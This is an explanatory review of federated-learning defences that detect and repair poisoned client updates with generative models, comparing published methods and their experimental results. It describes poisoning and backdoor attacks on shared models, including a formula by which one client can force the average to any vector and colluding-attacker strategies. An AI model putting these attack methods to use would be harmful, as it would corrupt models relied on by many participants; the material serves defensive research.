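# Repairing suspicious client updates in federated learning with generative models

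## Poisoned updates and the idea of repairing them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into the shared model. Because the server never sees the records, it cannot check how a participant arrived at its changes, and a malicious participant can send changes that damage the model for everyone. Most defences leave suspicious changes out of the average or give them less weight. A few defences replace them with the outputs of a generative model, a neural network whose outputs resemble its training examples. They train this generative model on changes that appear honest.

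### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). At the start of round $t$, the server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current global model, a vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ makes several passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's error, and ends with a local model $w_t^k$. The server averages the local models to produce the global model for the next round.

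It is convenient to write the same step in terms of changes. The client update $g_k$ is the local model minus the global model, which is also how Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, a review of 50 defence papers, define it. With $n$ clients in the round,

$$g_k = w_t^k - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the training examples, but the formulas below give every client the same weight $1/n$ unless they show another. The server's detector flags $m$ updates as suspicious, rightly or wrongly, and the other $n-m$ are accepted. Each update is a long vector, with 1,663,370 numbers for one of the small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits, one for each parameter.

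### Poisoning attacks

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the client's training examples and lets training run as usual. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, give label flipping as a typical case, in which the attacker swaps the labels of some examples so that the client learns, say, to read sevens as ones. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before it leaves the device. This gives the attacker more power because they can send any vector, including one that no dataset would produce.

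Plain averaging has no protection against it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one attacker who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector $u$. With equal weights, client $n$ only has to send

$$g_n = n\,u - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} g_k .$$

Such a vector is often very large and easy to spot, so attackers have reason to be subtler. One attack that Khan and colleagues use in their tests starts from the mean of the honest updates and searches for the largest shift in a harmful direction that still gets past the server's aggregation rule.

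Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack causes errors on only some of them. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary test accuracy can stay high even when a backdoor works perfectly. The usual measure of an attack's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacker-chosen inputs on which the final model behaves as the attacker wants.

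Several malicious clients may collude, and in a Sybil attack one party creates many false clients to do so. Blanchard and colleagues show that colluding attackers can defeat a server that picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker can do little against this rule. With two or more, all but one send vectors far from the other updates, which pulls the mean of all updates towards them. The last attacker sends exactly that mean, and the server selects it. Researchers call participants that misbehave arbitrarily "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that covers faulty machines as well as malicious ones.

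### Honest clients that look like attackers

Detecting an attacker would be fairly easy if all honest updates were alike, but honest clients with different data send different updates. Honest updates are alike when the clients' data are IID, meaning that every client draws its examples independently from the same distribution. In practice, the data on a phone reflect one person's habits, and McMahan and colleagues list such non-IID data as one of the defining features of the federated setting.

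A small example, with numbers invented for the purpose, shows the difficulty. A model has two parameters. Increasing the first improves its accuracy on a common class of pictures, and increasing the second improves it on a rare class. Five clients send updates:

| Client | Situation | Update | Distance from (1.0, 0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest, common class | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.00 |
| 2 | honest, common class | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 |
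| 3 | honest, common class | (1.1, −0.1) | 0.14 |
| 4 | honest, rare class | (0.0, 1.0) | 1.41 |
| 5 | attacker, harms the rare class | (1.0, −0.6) | 0.60 |

The updates from the first three clients cluster around (1.0, 0.0). Client 4's update is more than twice as far from them as the update from client 5, the attacker, because only client 4 has pictures of the rare class. A detector that flags the most distant update therefore flags client 4 and accepts client 5. The average of the accepted updates is then (1.0, −0.15), which makes the model worse on the rare class. Without a defence, the average would have been (0.8, 0.08), which would have made the model slightly better on that class.

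### The usual responses

One response is to replace the mean with a statistic that outliers cannot move far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median, in which the server sorts the $n$ proposed changes to each parameter and takes the middle one. An enormous value from an attacker moves the median no more than a slightly high one would. In the example the median is (1.0, 0.0), so neither the attacker nor client 4 affects the second parameter. The paper's proofs assume that every machine samples its data from the same distribution.

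Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update. If the server expects at most $f$ attackers, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest score. Far-away vectors do not enter the scores of the honest majority, so the trick of dragging the mean no longer works. The proof requires $2f+2<n$ and, again, that honest updates come from a common distribution. With $f=1$, the five clients above score 0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 3.62 and 0.62. Krum adopts client 1's update, and the honest client 4 has by far the worst score. A variant called MultiKrum keeps several well-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer it, although Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved its robustness only in February 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

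The remaining common response is to detect and then drop. FLDetector, one of the defences in the review by Khan and colleagues, computes a suspicion score for each client and removes the clients it identifies as malicious. If $F$ is the set of flagged clients, the server averages what is left:

$$a = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{k\notin F} g_k .$$

Some papers call this a "dropout-based" defence. It has nothing to do with dropout in neural networks, where training switches off random units.

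Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how such rules treat minorities when no client is attacking. They trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and made each successive digit class rarer than the one before. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. On IID data, both robust rules came close to 98%. The missing accuracy corresponds to a model that has learned only the two or three most common classes. Centred clipping, another robust rule, avoided this loss. It shortens updates that lie far from a reference point but still averages all of them, and it reached 98.78% in the same test.

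The same authors designed an attack that exploits this weakness, in which five of 25 clients copy the update of one honest client. Each copy is identical to an honest update, so the server has no grounds for rejecting it, but together the copies make one client's data look like the majority's. On non-IID data, accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, compared with 92.73% for plain averaging.

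### What dropping loses

The cost of dropping depends on what the flagged clients would have contributed. The honest counterpart $h_k$ of a flagged client is the update it would have sent had it trained honestly on its own clean data. For an honest client flagged by mistake, $h_k$ equals $g_k$. For an attacker the server never sees it. Suppose the detector has caught every attacker, and let $\bar h$ be the mean of the honest counterparts of the $m$ flagged clients. The ideal average over all $n$ clients is then $\frac{n-m}{n}a + \frac{m}{n}\bar h$, and dropping misses it by

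$$a - \left(\frac{n-m}{n}\,a + \frac{m}{n}\,\bar h\right) = \frac{m}{n}\,(a-\bar h).$$

Dropping flagged updates therefore does little harm when the flagged clients hold much the same data as the others, but a lot when there are many of them or their data is different. In the five-client example, suppose the attacker's clean data is of the common class, so that its honest update would have been (1.0, 0.0). A server that drops clients 4 and 5 gets (1.0, 0.0), whereas the ideal average is (0.8, 0.2). The model gets no training on the rare class in that round, and it never learns that class if the detector flags client 4 every time.

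Experiments partly support this. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) tests a filter that scores updates and drops some of them, and reports how many honest updates it accepted. The simulation had 100 clients, with ten active per round. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with nearly IID data and no attackers, a version that rejects every update scoring below the round's mean accepted only 60% of the honest updates. Accuracy was still 0.88, the same as with plain averaging, so a server can discard many honest updates without visibly reducing accuracy when clients are similar. A version with a fixed threshold accepted only 3% of the honest updates, and accuracy fell to 0.56.

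Results were erratic on strongly non-IID data. Again without attackers, the mean-score version reached 0.71 accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above plain averaging at 0.69. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, it ended at 0.10, the level of guessing, while plain averaging reached 0.85. Zafar and colleagues describe their method as resilient to such data, which is hard to reconcile with the Fashion-MNIST result. The accuracy figures alone do not show whether the collapse came from losing particular clients' data or from filter scores that were useless from the start.

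### Repair

Repair keeps a place in the average for every client. The server leaves the accepted updates as they are and puts a generated vector $r_k$, the replacement, where each flagged update stood:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k\notin F} g_k + \sum_{k\in F} r_k\right).$$

In *Fortifying Federated Learning*, a two-page conference paper from December 2025, Tsai, Ban and colleagues propose repairing suspicious updates with a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. A related defence from 2023, FPD, also reconstructs updates, but there is little other work directly on this idea. In the classification by Khan and colleagues, repair would fall under "update modification", which already includes FedRecover, a method that estimates honest updates from stored history after an attack.

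If $\bar r$ is the mean replacement, the repaired average differs from the ideal average by $\frac{m}{n}(\bar r-\bar h)$. Repair therefore improves on dropping in a given round only if $\bar r$ is closer than the accepted mean $a$ to the mean honest counterpart $\bar h$. This is difficult because the server cannot observe the attackers' honest counterparts and has to infer them from other clients' updates and any useful information left in the flagged update.

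The networks meant to do this are based on the autoencoder. An encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt version is close to the original, and the remaining distance between them is the reconstruction error. Because the code is much shorter than the input, the network can't copy the input and has to rebuild it using regularities that its training examples share. An autoencoder trained on clean pictures of sevens will therefore tend to return a scratched seven without the scratch.

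Repair applies the same effect to updates, with the aim of removing the poison from poisoned ones. Training does not guarantee this. A harmful change may survive if the code can represent it, and the unusual contribution of an honest client with rare data may be removed because it is also irregular.

An ordinary autoencoder produces new examples poorly, because a code chosen at random may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder addresses this by having its encoder produce a probability distribution over codes for each input. Training draws a code from that distribution, and a penalty keeps the distributions for all inputs close to one fixed bell-shaped distribution. Nearby codes then decode to similar outputs, and a random draw from the fixed distribution usually decodes to something plausible.

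A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) gives both its encoder and decoder an extra input, called the condition. If the condition is a digit label, the decoder turns the label "seven" and a random code into a new picture of a seven. Client updates have no such obvious label, so the designer has to choose what to use instead.

### Generating data to test updates

Several similar-sounding defences use generative models to select client updates rather than repair them. They generate training examples, or features of such examples, run each client's model on them, and use the results to decide which updates to keep. In FedGuard (Chelli, Prigent and colleagues, 2023), every client trains a CVAE on its own data, and the server samples synthetic validation data from these networks. *FEDGUARD* reports successful defence with 100 clients, up to half of them malicious. The generative model is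 the same type that Tsai and colleagues use, but it learns to produce data, and no generated update enters the average.

Zafar and colleagues filter client models with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). Such a network normally trains a generator, which turns random noise and a label into an example, against a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated examples from real ones. Here the current global model, which stays fixed, replaces the discriminator, and the generator learns to produce inputs that the global model assigns to the requested label, so the server needs no real data to train it. The server then tests every client's model on the synthetic inputs and accepts the models that score above a fixed threshold, those that score above the mean, or those in the better of two clusters.

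Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) object in *FedFG* that this arrangement depends on the global model, which guides the generator badly if early attacks have already poisoned it. In FedFG the clients train the generators themselves using flow matching, which learns to move random noise step by step towards realistic data. Each client keeps the part of its network that reads raw inputs and uploads only a classifier and a generator of intermediate features. The server averages the generators, feeds synthetic features to all the classifiers, and measures how often each is right and how far its predictions differ from the others'. This reduces the dependence on the global model but adds a dependence on the preliminary average, which includes malicious clients' generators because the server computes it before testing anything.

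FedFG then removes clients whose predictions differ too much or whose accuracy is too low, and weights the rest by accuracy. As with ordinary dropping, an honest client that fails either test contributes nothing to that round's model.

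## Two published defences that reconstruct updates

Two published defences go beyond selecting updates and include a neural network's output in the average. Tsai and colleagues propose repair in the strict sense, replacing each malicious update with a generated one. FPD, which has been tested much more extensively, instead drops the updates its server detects as malicious and reconstructs some of the rest.

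### A conditional autoencoder for malicious updates

Tsai and colleagues presented their design at MobiSec, a conference on mobile internet security. They argue that existing defences fail when the detector is inaccurate or when there are more attackers than the aggregation rule can tolerate. In their design, the server trains a CVAE on benign client updates, which then turns each malicious update into what the paper calls a benign equivalent. The CVAE takes only parameter changes as input, so the server doesn't need access to clients' training data.

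Training minimises the mean squared error between the rebuilt update and the original, plus the penalty on the code distributions, which is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The training updates came from simulated clients with non-IID data. Tsai and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, as is common, to give each client its own random mix of classes. To keep the CVAE small, they cut each update into segments and trained it on the segments.

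They tested the defence with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They report an attack success rate of 0% on both datasets. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was within 2% of that of existing defences, and slightly higher than theirs on CIFAR-100.

An ASR of exactly 0% is surprisingly low, because even an unattacked model makes some errors that match the attacker's goal. For example, a clean model that classifies 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would assign about 1.1% of the pictures from other classes to any given target class. The reported figure may reflect rounding, a small set of test inputs, or a definition of success that excludes accidental hits. It also applies only to targeted attacks. For untargeted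 attacks the relevant measure is accuracy, and "within 2%" is hard to interpret without the accuracy of the other defences.

The paper leaves out most of what a reader would need to reproduce or judge these results:

- It does not identify the condition. This could describe the client's data, the training round or the position of a segment in the update, and each choice would give a different defence.
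- It does not name the attack or give the attackers' share of the clients. A single clumsy attacker among a hundred clients is a much easier test than 40 careful ones.
- It gives no timings, although it calls the extra load on the server "moderate and manageable".
- It contains no comparison with plain dropping.

The most important missing comparison is with dropping the flagged updates. If the detector catches every attacker, dropping their updates also keeps the backdoor out of the model, so the detector alone could account for an ASR of 0%. The CVAE would then help only if it gave higher accuracy than dropping, and a replacement that merely resembles the average accepted update would add nothing. The paper's claim of "almost the same" accuracy as existing defences does not establish whether the CVAE improves on dropping.

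Repair also has the weakness that Tsai and colleagues criticise in other defences. The server replaces only the updates it believes are malicious, so any attack it misses stays in the average. Repair reduces the harm from detection errors only when the server flags an honest client by mistake, because the replacement may keep some of that client's contribution. Tsai and colleagues do not explain how the server recognises malicious updates or obtains benign ones for training. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public code, related thesis or longer version of the paper.

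### Combining the method with ShieldFL

Tsai and colleagues describe their method as a module that works with existing defences, such as ShieldFL. *ShieldFL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) addresses poisoning in systems where the server may not read the updates. These systems encrypt updates because a server can sometimes recover details of a client's training data from them, but encryption also hides malicious updates from an ordinary detector. Clients in ShieldFL send gradients, which for this purpose are client updates with the sign reversed.

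Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* before criticising it. A key centre issues a public encryption key and splits the matching secret key between two servers, so neither can decrypt anything alone. Each client encrypts its gradient and sends it to the first server. The first server, with the second's help, checks that every gradient has length 1, so no client can gain influence by sending a long vector.

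The servers then compare each gradient with the previous round's aggregate by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradient least similar to the previous aggregate becomes the "poisonous baseline" $g_*$, and every client receives a weight that grows as its gradient turns away from this baseline:

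$$c_i = \frac{1-\cos(g_i, g_*)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\cos(g_j, g_*)\bigr)}, \qquad \text{aggregate} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, g_i .$$

The baseline gradient has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its weight is zero. Every gradient that points in a different direction keeps some weight. ShieldFL therefore does not produce the list of flagged updates that a repair module needs. A designer could set a threshold and replace any update whose weight falls below it, but Tsai and colleagues do not describe such a rule.

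Ma and colleagues tested ShieldFL on MNIST (the handwritten digits), KDDCup99 and Amazon. They report accuracy gains of 30% to 80% over existing defences under two poisoning attacks, on IID and non-IID data alike. The weighting can still go badly wrong when an honest client is the outlier, as the five-client example from the previous section shows. Assume that the last aggregate pointed along (1.0, 0.0), and scale all five updates to length 1. Client 4, the honest one with the rare class, is at right angles to the last aggregate and becomes the poisonous baseline. The attacker points furthest away from client 4 and so receives the largest weight:

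| Client | Similarity to last aggregate | Similarity to baseline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 2, honest | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3, honest | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4, honest, rare class | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5, attacker | 0.86 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

The aggregate is (0.95, −0.17), which makes the model worse on the rare class. A repair module that used these weights would replace client 4's update and keep the attacker's. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the effect, but an honest outlier can become the baseline in any number of dimensions.

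Encryption is a more basic obstacle to combining the two methods. To compare two encrypted vectors, the first server adds the same random noise to both and sends them to the second server. The second server decrypts the noisy vectors, multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and returns the encrypted sum. The first server then removes the effect of the noise. This gives it the similarity, a single number that is enough to set a weight, without revealing either vector to it.

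A CVAE needs every number in the benign updates for training and every number in a flagged update to encode it. ShieldFL uses a version of Paillier encryption, which allows a server to add encrypted numbers but not to multiply them by one another or apply the nonlinear functions of a neural network, so the CVAE cannot run on ShieldFL's encrypted gradients. If the server decrypts them, it gives up the privacy ShieldFL is meant to provide. Generating replacements from the condition and a random code would avoid reading the flagged updates, but the server would still have to read benign ones for training. *Dual Defense*, a paper on combining privacy with protection against poisoning, describes the same conflict for anomaly detection methods, most of which need unencrypted updates.

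ShieldFL's encryption would also be hard to use with a model as large as ResNet-18. According to Wu and colleagues, an encrypted number in ShieldFL takes at least 6,144 bits at a common security level, and ShieldFL encrypts each number in a gradient separately. A gradient for ResNet-18's 11 million parameters would take up more than eight gigabytes, compared with about 44 megabytes in unencrypted 32-bit form. If Tsai and colleagues did include ShieldFL in their experiments, they probably used its weighting rule without the encryption.

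Wu and colleagues also argue that ShieldFL fails to keep gradients private. Because both vectors in a comparison carry the same noise, the second server can subtract one from the other to get the exact difference between a client's gradient and the last aggregate. All clients receive that aggregate, and if one of them passes it to the second server, the server can work out every client's gradient. Their own scheme uses a form of encryption that also permits multiplication, and it adds noise to the results of a calculation instead of its inputs. This kind of encryption could in principle allow a small neural network to run on encrypted updates, but Wu and colleagues use it only to check lengths and compute similarities.

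### FPD: two filters before the autoencoder

*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents the four-pronged defence (FPD), which is designed to stop both independent and colluding attackers. Defences against independent attackers usually assume that honest updates resemble each other, so they remove outliers, whereas defences against collusion assume that malicious updates resemble each other, so they penalise similarity. A server that simply applied both would reject honest clients. FPD rejects updates for similarity only when it exceeds a high, fixed limit, then looks for outliers among the rest. The server needs neither clean data of its own nor an estimate of the number of attackers.

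FPD begins by choosing which clients take part. The server records how often each client's updates have passed its filters, both over the whole training run and over the client's ten most recent appearances. It uses whichever record is worse. If that record contains $B$ passes and $M$ rejections, the server draws the client's selection probability from a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean

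$$\frac{1+B}{2+B+M}.$$

A client that has failed eight of its last ten checks therefore has a mean selection probability of 3/12, or 0.25, even if it had a long clean history before that. This prevents an attacker from building up trust early and relying on it for long afterwards. All clients take part in the first ten rounds, which gives the server an initial record for each one.

The collusion filter rejects any update whose cosine similarity with another client's update exceeds 0.8. Wan and colleagues chose this limit because they expect honest updates to be less similar than that, even on IID data. The filter would catch the copying attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, but it would also reject the honest update that was copied.

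The outlier filter works on momentum, which adds a client's earlier updates to its current one in order to reduce random differences. If client $k$ last took part in round $t_k$, its momentum vector in round $t$ is

$$v_t^k = g_t^k + \lambda^{\,t-t_k}\, v_{t_k}^k, \qquad \hat v_t^k = \frac{v_t^k}{\lVert v_t^k\rVert},$$

where the second expression scales the vector to length 1. With the value $\lambda = 0.1$ used in the experiments, little of the past survives. One tenth of the old vector carries over from the round before, and one thousandth after a gap of three rounds. The server finds the direction in which the scaled vectors vary most and scores each by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.

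The k-means clustering algorithm then divides the scores into a high group and a low group. The server drops the high group unless the two groups' mean vectors are similar enough. On CIFAR-10 the similarity threshold is a cosine of 0, so the server drops clients only when the two means are at least 90 degrees apart.

### Rebuilding the updates that pass

The autoencoder comes last and deals with malicious updates that are too close to honest ones for the filters to separate. For each remaining vector, the server computes the reconstruction error

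$$e_k = \lVert \hat v_t^k - A(\hat v_t^k)\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ stands for the autoencoder. It runs k-means again, this time on the errors. Vectors in the high-error group give way to their reconstructions, and the others stay as they are. If $L$ is the set of clients with low errors, $H$ the set with high errors and $m$ the number of clients the filters have removed, the average with equal weights is

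$$\frac{1}{n-m}\left(\sum_{k\in L} \hat v_t^k + \sum_{k\in H} A(\hat v_t^k)\right).$$

Unlike the repair formula in the previous section, this average leaves out the $m$ flagged clients, as any dropping defence would. Only updates that passed both filters can be reconstructed. The vectors in this average also have length 1, so the size of each client's update is lost.

FPD's autoencoder is unconditional. It receives the same kind of vector from every client, with no other information about the client or its data. It is also not variational, so a given input always produces the same output.

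Unlike the outlier filter, the second k-means split has no similarity check. It divides the vectors into two groups whenever their errors differ, so the server rebuilds some of them in every round, even when no client is malicious. The server is likely to rebuild the vector of an honest client with unusual data, because an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly.

The server trains the autoencoder on scaled momentum vectors from past rounds that it judged reliable. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the denoising therefore depends on the filters. A disguised malicious update that passes the filters can become a training example, and the autoencoder can then learn to reproduce it.

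To save time, the autoencoder covers only the weights between the last two layers of the client's network, which Wan and colleagues regard as decisive for classification. Poison in earlier layers does not raise the reconstruction error, and the autoencoder cannot correct it. Wan and colleagues do not give the autoencoder's layer sizes, but they have published their code.

### What FPD's experiments found

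Wan and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, for 100 rounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over three repeats. By default the data were moderately non-IID, with a skew of 0.5 on a scale where 0.1 means IID. They used label flipping and three attacks in which malicious clients alter their updates directly:

- In "little is enough" (LIE), colluding attackers add a disturbance to an honest update that is small enough to escape detection but large enough to do damage.
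- In inner product manipulation (IPM), colluding attackers reverse the direction of an honest update.
- In sign flipping, each attacker reverses the signs in its own update.

On CIFAR-10 under LIE, FPD reached 73.43% accuracy, compared with 75.51% for plain averaging without attackers. The best competitor, FLTrust, which compares client updates with one the server computes from its own clean data, reached 56.20%. The coordinate-wise median reached 50.47%, and Krum reached 10.00%, the level of guessing. When Wan and colleagues raised the attackers' share to 48%, FPD still reached 71.61%, while FLTrust fell to 46.42%. On strongly skewed data, with a skew of 0.95, FPD reached 53.61% under attack, close to the 54.41% for plain averaging without attackers.

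These comparisons concern the whole system. To isolate the parts, Wan and colleagues removed one step at a time, on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, are:

| Version | LIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 73.43 | 73.96 | 74.26 | 73.42 |
| Without client selection | 72.86 | 72.52 | 72.38 | 70.05 |
| Without the collusion filter | 68.58 | 71.71 | 73.89 | 73.34 |
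| Without the outlier filter | 72.30 | 72.43 | 63.76 | 67.96 |
| Without denoising | 71.42 | 72.57 | 71.89 | 71.41 |

Removing the autoencoder makes FPD worse by 2.01 points under LIE, 1.39 under IPM, 2.37 under label flipping and 2.01 under sign flipping. The paper's text gives the range as 1.39 to 3.01 points, but the largest difference in its table is 2.37. Even without the autoencoder, FPD is 15 points ahead of FLTrust under LIE, so most of its advantage comes from the other steps.

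Gains of one to two points are not much larger than the uncertainty in these experiments. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. It also gives two accuracies for the complete defence under label flipping, 74.26% in the table above and 73.14% in another table that appears to use the same setting. With the lower figure, the gain from denoising shrinks from 2.37 to 1.25 points. However, denoising improves accuracy under all four attacks, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

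The reason denoising helps is less clear. Wan and colleagues added the autoencoder to counter subtle attacks such as LIE, yet it helps just as much against sign flipping, which is much cruder, and slightly more against label flipping. It may correct malicious updates of every kind that get past the filters. It may also improve accuracy by smoothing irregular honest updates, in which case it would help even without an attack. Running FPD without attackers, both with and without the autoencoder, would separate these explanations, but Wan and colleagues do not report such a test.

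The ablation also compares rebuilding high-error updates with leaving them unchanged. Wan and colleagues did not test dropping these updates, which would also remove their irregular parts, so that removal alone could explain the gain. All their tests use untargeted attacks and measure accuracy, so the results provide no evidence on backdoors.

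## Deciding which updates to replace and which to learn from

Tsai and colleagues and FPD both rely on the server to separate suspicious updates from trustworthy ones. In a repair defence this sorting step feeds two others. The server replaces the updates it flags, and it can train the generative model on the updates it accepts. Sorting errors therefore cost more than they would in a defence that only drops updates:

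- A false negative is a malicious update that the detector accepts. It enters the average, and it also becomes a training example from which the generative model can learn to reproduce poison.
- A false positive is an honest update that the detector flags. A generated vector takes its place in the average, and the generative model loses an example of that client's honest updates.

### Detection by reconstruction error

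FPD's filters compare updates with one another, but several other detectors use an autoencoder for the sorting as well. They work in four steps:

1. The server trains the autoencoder on examples it believes to be benign.
2. In each round, it computes a shorter description $x_k$ of what client $k$ has sent, because a full update is too long to process cheaply.
3. It passes $x_k$ through the autoencoder and calculates the reconstruction error $e_k$ in the same way as FPD.
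4. It flags every client whose error exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The method works if the autoencoder reconstructs honest inputs well and malicious ones badly. Designers have to choose the description, the threshold and the training examples, and any of these choices can break this condition.

### Detectors that look at weights

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, appear to have been the first to use this approach in federated learning. They represent each update by a "surrogate vector", a random sample of its numbers, and feed this vector to a variational autoencoder (VAE). The threshold is the mean reconstruction error of all clients in the round. An attacker cannot know it in advance, because the server computes it only after every update has arrived.

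Li and colleagues use a linear regression model to show that the damage from malicious updates depends on the attackers' share of the total weight and on the noise they add. They argue that small amounts of noise do little harm, so an attacker who wants to do serious damage has to send an update that differs enough from honest ones for the detector to recognise it. They tested the method on handwritten characters and tweets with 100 clients per round, of whom 20 to 50 were malicious. They report that it removed almost all the effects of added noise, sign flipping and backdoors.

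The trade-off is less convincing for attacks that do harm with small changes, such as LIE and backdoors. *FREPD* (2021) reports a test on MNIST with 30% backdoor attackers, in which the detector of Li and colleagues let some malicious updates through and the backdoor often worked.

FREPD keeps the sampled weights and the mean threshold but adds a second check. The server trains its VAE on the updates from the first five rounds and fits a probability distribution to their errors. It chooses among eight types of distribution with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. In later rounds it removes the updates with above-average errors, then checks how probable the remaining errors are under the fitted distribution. The rule for this second check is unclear, because the server accepts updates with a higher probability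 than 90% of all updates, which, taken literally, would leave only about a tenth of them.

In tests with 10% and 30% attackers, FREPD had the best accuracy on MNIST and on a set of vehicle sensor data. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it came second to the geometric median under two of three untargeted attacks. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. FREPD also uses it to combine the updates that pass its filter, so in those two tests the filter lowered accuracy. Using the geometric median also makes FREPD hard to compare with the method of Li and colleagues, which averages the accepted updates.

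FedCVAE (Gu and Yang, 2021) compares clients with each other before using a CVAE. According to *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025), the server subtracts the geometric median of the sampled weight vectors from each vector, so that a typical client ends up near zero. It then passes the differences through the CVAE, conditioned on the round number, and uses the mean error as its threshold. The CVAE is untrained, and it gives small errors for inputs near zero and large errors for inputs far from it. Ben Ghali and colleagues note that FedCVAE's results on non-IID data cover only attacks of exaggerated size, which are fairly easy to detect.

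An untrained network contains no information about honest updates. If it returns values near zero for any input, the reconstruction error is roughly the squared distance from the geometric median, which the server could compute directly. In the five-client example from the first section, the geometric median is (1.0, 0.0) and the squared distances are 0.00, 0.02, 0.02, 2.00 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.48, so the server flags only client 4, the honest client with the rare class, and accepts the attacker.

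### Detectors that look at behaviour

A small change to a model's weights can be hard to find among millions of numbers but still clearly affect how the model processes an image. In *FedCAM*, Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024) therefore examine activation maps, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given input. The server keeps a small "trigger set" of images, unrelated to backdoor triggers. It runs each client's model on these images and records the activations of the second-to-last layer. It then subtracts the geometric median across clients and passes the result through a CVAE conditioned on the image's label, which the server knows because it chose the images. The threshold is again the mean error.

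Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM on MNIST with IID data, 1,000 clients and 50 participants per round. With 10% and 30% attackers, it performed about as well as FedCVAE against added noise and sign flipping. It outperformed FedCVAE when attackers sent a constant value for every parameter and when they planted a backdoor. Its accuracy stayed at about 90% under the backdoor attack.

FL-CLEANER, which shares two authors with FedCAM, adapts the method to non-IID data. Ben Ghali and colleagues found that under FedCAM, honest clients with the most unusual data often had errors similar to those of attackers. They trained the CVAE on activations from a later stage of simulated training and replaced the mean threshold. They tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. It flagged every attacker and no honest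 clients under four untargeted attacks. When nobody attacked, it flagged less than 1% of honest clients.

FL-CLEANER also held the attack success rate to 0.3% or less in four backdoor tests. Only two of these tests are informative, because in the other two the backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. In the informative tests, FL-CLEANER reduced the rate from 95.4% to 0.2% on MNIST and from 100% to 0.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

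These are the best sorting results among the detectors described here, but they come from two simple image datasets. Ben Ghali and colleagues assume that attackers know the defence, yet none of the attacks they tested uses that knowledge. Their comparison with FedCVAE is also uncertain, because they describe its CVAE as untrained but say they trained it on 10,000 images for the experiments.

None of these detectors can produce replacement updates. The VAEs used by Li and colleagues and by FREPD rebuild only a sample of an update's numbers, and FL-CLEANER's CVAE rebuilds activations, from which the server cannot simply recover the weights. A server that uses one of these detectors to sort updates needs a second network to repair them.

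### Setting the threshold

A mean threshold flags clients whose error is above the mean, so it flags some in every round unless all errors are equal. Ben Ghali and colleagues point out that it flags almost half of the honest clients when nobody attacks. A defence that drops flagged updates can sometimes tolerate this if the clients hold similar data. In a defence that repairs them, generated vectors would make up about half of the average even in a round without attackers.

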